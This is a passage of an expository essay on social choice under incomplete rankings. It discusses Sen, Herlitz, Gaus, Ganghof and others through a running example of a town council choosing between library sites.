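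Sen's example is Ashraf, who opposes a terrorist group that threatens to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, killing nobody, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf can prevent only one of these. After thinking as hard as he can, he may conclude that neither choice is at least as good as the other. He can still make other comparisons, and would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria. So he has good reason to choose one of the two maximal options and reject the rest. Sen disagrees with the objection that Ashraf's reasoning isn't finished until he finds a best option. He grants that a complete ranking would be helpful, but says this is no reason to think that one exists.

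Ashraf's gap is what Sen calls assertive incompleteness, since it is the conclusion of Ashraf's reasoning. Incompleteness is tentative if the person is still looking for information or thinking. In both cases, Sen recommends choosing a maximal option when it is time to decide. He illustrates this with Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks. Sen prefers to think that one stack was better and the ass couldn't tell which. He prefers this to the common view that the ass was indifferent, because an indifferent ass could have eaten from either stack without loss. On Sen's reading, the ass starved because it insisted on an optimal choice, though eating from either stack would have been better.

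### Picking any undominated option

The simplest method is to let someone pick any undominated option, meaning one that the group ranks nothing above. The group can always do this. But under the Pareto rule, any option that one voter ranks first is undominated, so the list may be long, which gives whoever picks from it a lot of power.

In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Anders Herlitz raises a further problem for groups that choose more than once. Suppose the town could also buy site a together with the garden next to it (a+). All four voters prefer a+ to a, but they still don't all agree on how either compares with b.

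1. This year the council chooses between a+ and b, and picks b.
2. Next year the garden is no longer for sale. The council reconsiders, and swaps b for a.

Both choices were undominated when the council made them, but the town ends up with option a when it could have had a+. If the garden comes back on the market, the council should be willing to pay to get it, and it could then repeat the same choices, paying each time. The council doesn't have to do this, but a policy of picking any undominated option allows it.

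Like Sartre's student, the council could avoid this by sticking to its first decision. But a council's members change, and new members may not feel bound by a choice their predecessors made for no particular reason. The council could also look ahead and refuse b this year if it expects to end up with a, but that only works if it can predict which sites will be for sale.

Herlitz also thinks that an undominated option is harder to justify than an optimal one. If two sites are equally good, that is reason enough to choose either, but if they are incomparable, a supporter of the rejected site can still ask why the council chose the other one. Sen agrees that reasoning can't select one maximal option over another, but he doesn't think we should regret this freedom.

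### Drawing lots

A lottery takes power away from whoever would otherwise have chosen. It also gives both sides a chance and doesn't require anyone to pretend that one site is better. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) points out that people's preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. A supporter of site a might resent the chair for picking site b but accept b if it were drawn by lottery.

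However, the chances in a lottery depend on how the group lists the options. If a+ and b are the undominated options, each has a chance of 1/2. If the seller then offers a+ with two garden layouts, and the voters disagree about which is better, there are three undominated options. Two of them are at site a, so site a's chance rises to 2/3 although nothing important has changed.

The town could draw a voter at random instead of an option, and choose whatever is at the top of that voter's ballot. Voters 1 and 2 have a+ at the top and voter 3 has b. Voter 4 has both at the top, so if she is drawn, the town tosses a coin. Site a+ then wins with probability 5/8 and b with probability 3/8. If every voter has a favourite layout, adding the second layout doesn't change the chances of the two sites. The winner is always undominated, because at least one voter ranks nothing above it.

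A lottery also ignores any remaining reasons to prefer one option. Gjesdal (2023), in *Agnosticism and Pluralism about Justice*, considers citizens who could decide how to vote by tossing a coin, consulting a haruspex (a Roman diviner who read animal entrails), or applying the principles of justice they have good reason to believe in. Gjesdal thinks any of these is sometimes permissible, but citizens shouldn't treat them as always equally good. Likewise, it would be odd for a town to draw lots between two sites before anyone had looked at them.

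### Keeping the status quo

The town could instead change its plans only if the group ranks the new option above the current one. This rule prevents the bad sequence with the garden. A council that has chosen b will never swap it for a, because the group doesn't rank a above b. Every change is an improvement, so by transitivity the town can't end up with something worse than it started with.

The result then depends heavily on where the town starts. A town that owns a will switch to a+, while an otherwise identical town that owns b will keep b. Under the Pareto rule, a single voter can also block any change.

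Political philosophers have a similar dispute about laws. Public reason liberals believe that the state may coerce people only if every reasonable citizen has adequate reason to accept the coercion. Citizens rank possible laws differently, so Gerald Gaus, a public reason liberal, narrows the list in two steps. He drops any law that everyone ranks below the same alternative, and then any law that at least one person ranks below having no law at all. He calls what remains the optimal eligible set. Citizens then choose one law from the set by voting.

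Gaus would make it harder to pass laws than to block them, for example by requiring a supermajority. He argues that people who want to coerce others have to justify it, so passing a tyrannical law is a worse mistake than failing to pass a good one. Ganghof (2012), in *Does Public Reason Require Supermajoritarian Democracy?*, replies that this can't be right if everyone agrees on which laws are in the set. By definition, every citizen prefers every law in the set to no law, so the set contains no tyrannical laws, and a bias toward inaction just gives some citizens more influence than others.

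Gaus's argument is stronger if people disagree about which laws belong in the set, because a majority could then pass a law that doesn't belong. Ganghof thinks the principle against coercion is too vague to settle even this case. He adds that laws are hard to pass and people tend to be attached to what they have, so the status quo already has an advantage even without a rule that favors it.

Ganghof's first point also applies to the library. If all four voters would rather have a library at any of the sites than have none, then building nothing is dominated, and the town can't defend it as the cautious choice.

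### Applying a second criterion

It seems more reasonable to decide by some further consideration, such as cost. The council first drops every dominated site, then takes the cheapest of those that remain. Herlitz calls this kind of procedure a two-step model. It gives the council a reason for its choice while still putting the voters' ranking first.

Suppose that site a is the cheapest to run, then b, then a+, because gardens need gardeners. The council now gets these results:

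| Sites for sale | Left after dropping dominated sites | Cheapest of those |
|---|---|---|
| a+, a, b | a+, b | b |
| a, b | a, b | a |

The council buys b if all three sites are for sale, but buys a if a+ is not for sale. It is hard to see why the absence of a+ should matter, since the council wasn't going to buy it anyway.

The procedure violates basic contraction consistency, which requires that an option permissible to choose from some list also be permissible to choose from any shorter list that contains it. Site b is permissible when there are three sites but not when there are two. The owner of b could exploit this to win the contract by persuading the owner of a to offer the garden as well. The town would never buy the garden, but the offer would eliminate a, the only site cheaper than b.

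The council might try to fix this by comparing the sites in pairs and using cost only when the voters have left a pair unranked. This is worse because every site then loses to another one. The voters prefer a+ to a, a beats b on cost, and b beats a+ on cost. Herlitz (2020), in *Nondeterminacy, cycles and rational choice*, points out that the usual criteria for rational choice rule out every option in such a cycle.

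Herlitz (2019), in *Nondeterminacy, Two-Step Models, and Justified Choice*, proposes that a group may use a second criterion only if it makes the first one more exact. Similarly, when we make the word "tall" precise, we may draw the line in many places, but we can't count someone as tall and a taller person as not tall. If the first criterion is a partial ranking, the second must be a completion of it, or at least must never reverse a comparison that the group has already made.

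Cost fails this test because it puts a above a+. But suppose voters are torn because a is central and b has parking, and the council decides that being central matters more. This puts a above b, and it must also put a+ above b, since a+ is just as central and has a garden too. If the council decides that parking matters more, b ranks above both.

Both decisions satisfy contraction consistency. A council that always uses the same completion in effect chooses the top option from one complete list, and that option stays at the top when we delete others. The council also can't go from a+ to b to a, because no completion ranks both b above a+ and a above b.

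The restriction rules out many considerations that councils use, such as cost, or fairness to a neighbourhood that lost out last time. Herlitz could reply that if cost matters, the voters should have considered it from the start. They might then not have agreed that a+ is better than a. This is a good reply if the voters knew the costs, but it means the council can't reserve cost for breaking deadlocks.

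A council that doesn't mind the trick with the garden could also reject contraction consistency and use cost anyway. Herlitz mentions this position but expects few people to accept it.

The restriction also doesn't determine which completion to use. The partial Borda count is a natural candidate. If every voter ranks x above y, then x gets more points than y on every ballot, so the count never reverses the Pareto ranking. But the council has to calculate the scores once and keep them, because recounting after dropping an option can once more violate contraction consistency. With a, b and c on the list, b wins. If the council drops c and recounts, a beats b by 5 to 3.

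### Talking it over or taking a vote

A few more weeks of discussion might close the gaps if some voters haven't visited site a or haven't thought about parking. It won't help if the gaps are the result of careful thought, and the town has no library while the discussion continues. Sen complains that advice to reflect more, or to find more information, avoids the question of what to do now.

Herlitz and Sadek (2021), in *Social choice, nondeterminacy and public reasoning*, start with independent criteria, such as religious freedom or giving priority to people who are worse off. These criteria can eliminate some options but sometimes can't rank the rest, and Herlitz and Sadek argue that the criteria then can't justify a choice either. They propose that society deliberate in public to generate new reasons, and use those reasons to rank the remaining options. Because deliberation creates these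 reasons, it can succeed even if there was no hidden answer to find.

Ruth Chang has a similar view about individuals. She holds that when a person's existing reasons don't settle a choice, the person can create a new reason by committing to one of the options. The philosopher Norman Daniels recommends a deliberative process for choosing between health policies when principles of fairness don't settle the choice.

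A choice made this way depends on the attitudes of the people it affects, and the losing side gets an explanation, which a coin toss can't provide. But the new reason is a second criterion, so if the town deliberates and concludes that it cares about low running costs, it will choose b when the garden is for sale and a when it isn't. To avoid this, the town would have to deliberate about how to weigh the considerations that divided the voters, such as parking and a central location. People may still disagree about that after a long discussion.

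Public reason liberals face an indeterminacy problem, because once they allow for how different citizens are, public reasons often fail to single out one law. Kogelmann (2017), in *Aggregating out of indeterminacy*, argues that Gaus's solution is unsatisfactory and that the methods of social choice theory can solve the problem, despite Gaus's doubts about them. Kogelmann wants to combine the opinions that citizens already have, whereas Herlitz and Sadek want citizens to produce more reasons until they can rank the options.

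Voting reaches an end even if nobody changes their mind, and it counts everyone's opinion. However, Kugelberg (2021), in *Social choice problems with public reason proceduralism*, argues that it brings back the problems of social choice theory. Political liberals usually require public reasons only for society's basic institutions, and accept other laws if a justified procedure selects them. If that procedure is majority voting, three acceptable laws can form a majority cycle, just as three candidates can. Kugelberg suggests that public reasons should cover more laws, because they could then order people's preferences in a way that avoids such problems. Kogelmann, by contrast, would use voting where public reasons are incomplete.

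The town also has to agree on a voting rule, and on the original four ballots the partial Borda count elects b while uniform plurality elects a. Ganghof notes that if citizens can't agree on laws, the same disagreement may return when they try to agree on procedures. He answers that equality is the default, so anyone who wants a procedure that favours some voters or results has to justify it to everyone. If they can't, the group should use majority rule or another neutral procedure. This narrows the choice but doesn't decide between the two rules, since both treat voters and sites equally.

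### Does a choice complete the ranking?

Some theorists think a group's ranking can't have gaps for long. Puppe and Tasnádi therefore require a complete group ranking, because the choices the group would make from every possible shortlist fill every gap. For example, if it would choose a from a and b, a from a and c, and b from b and c, we can infer the ranking a, b, c.

This works only if the choices are consistent with one another. Our council would choose a+ over a because of the voters, a over b because of cost, and b over a+ because of cost, so its choices form a cycle. Contraction consistency rules out such cycles. If a group picks one option from every shortlist and satisfies this principle, then whatever it picks from x, y and z it must also pick from each pair that contains that option. One of any three options therefore beats the other two, so the pairwise choices contain no cycles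 and form a complete ranking.

Even then, the ranking describes what the group would choose, and the group may not think those options are better. If the town has to choose between a and b today and a coin toss picks a, the result doesn't show that the town prefers a. It could toss again next year and get b without having changed its mind. Sen (1997) calls this decisional inescapability, meaning that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. If the council later treats the choice of a as evidence that residents want central sites, it will plan the next school around a preference the town never expressed.

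Puppe and Tasnádi can reply that their theorems apply to any procedure that always produces a complete ranking, whatever the ranking means. That seems right, but a town that needs only one library doesn't need such a procedure.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, discuss a way to separate judgment from choice. They study people who are unsure how likely events are, and who hold x to be at least as good as y only if x has at least as high an expected value under every probability they find plausible. Under one of their principles, if people have the same tastes and none of them holds x to be at least as good as y, the group shouldn't either. People's reluctance to judge therefore affects the group's judgment.

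In a variant of their example, Ann and Bob are considering a reform. It is worth 30 to each of them if it goes well and −70 if it goes badly, while the current policy is worth 0. Both think the probability that it goes well is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8. The expected value of the reform is therefore between −10 and 10, so neither of them can rank it against the current policy. By the principle, the group must not hold either policy to be at least as good as the other, so its ranking cannot be complete.

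Oddly, the group could have a complete ranking if Ann and Bob disagreed. If Bob thought the probability was between 0.2 and 0.3, the group could use any single probability from 0.3 to 0.6 without violating the principle, and it would keep the current policy. If Ann and Bob share the same range, the group has to keep the whole range, so its ranking still has a gap.

So Kurata and Nakamura describe a second approach, which separates the two tasks. The group first combines everyone's preferences into a ranking that may have gaps. It then builds a complete ranking on top, by giving each option a score between its lowest and highest expected value. The result depends on how much weight the group puts on the lowest value:

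| Weight on the lowest value | Score of the reform | Score of the current policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 0 | current policy |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0 | reform |

Kurata and Nakamura acknowledge that the complete ranking violates their principle, since it compares policies that neither Ann nor Bob could compare. But the group still has the incomplete ranking, so anyone can check which comparisons came from Ann and Bob and which came from the weight. If the group uses the same weight for every option, the scores never reverse a comparison in the incomplete ranking, because an option with a higher expected value at every plausible probability has a higher minimum and a higher maximum. The scores therefore pass Herlitz's test for a second criterion, though Ann and Bob still have to agree on the weight.
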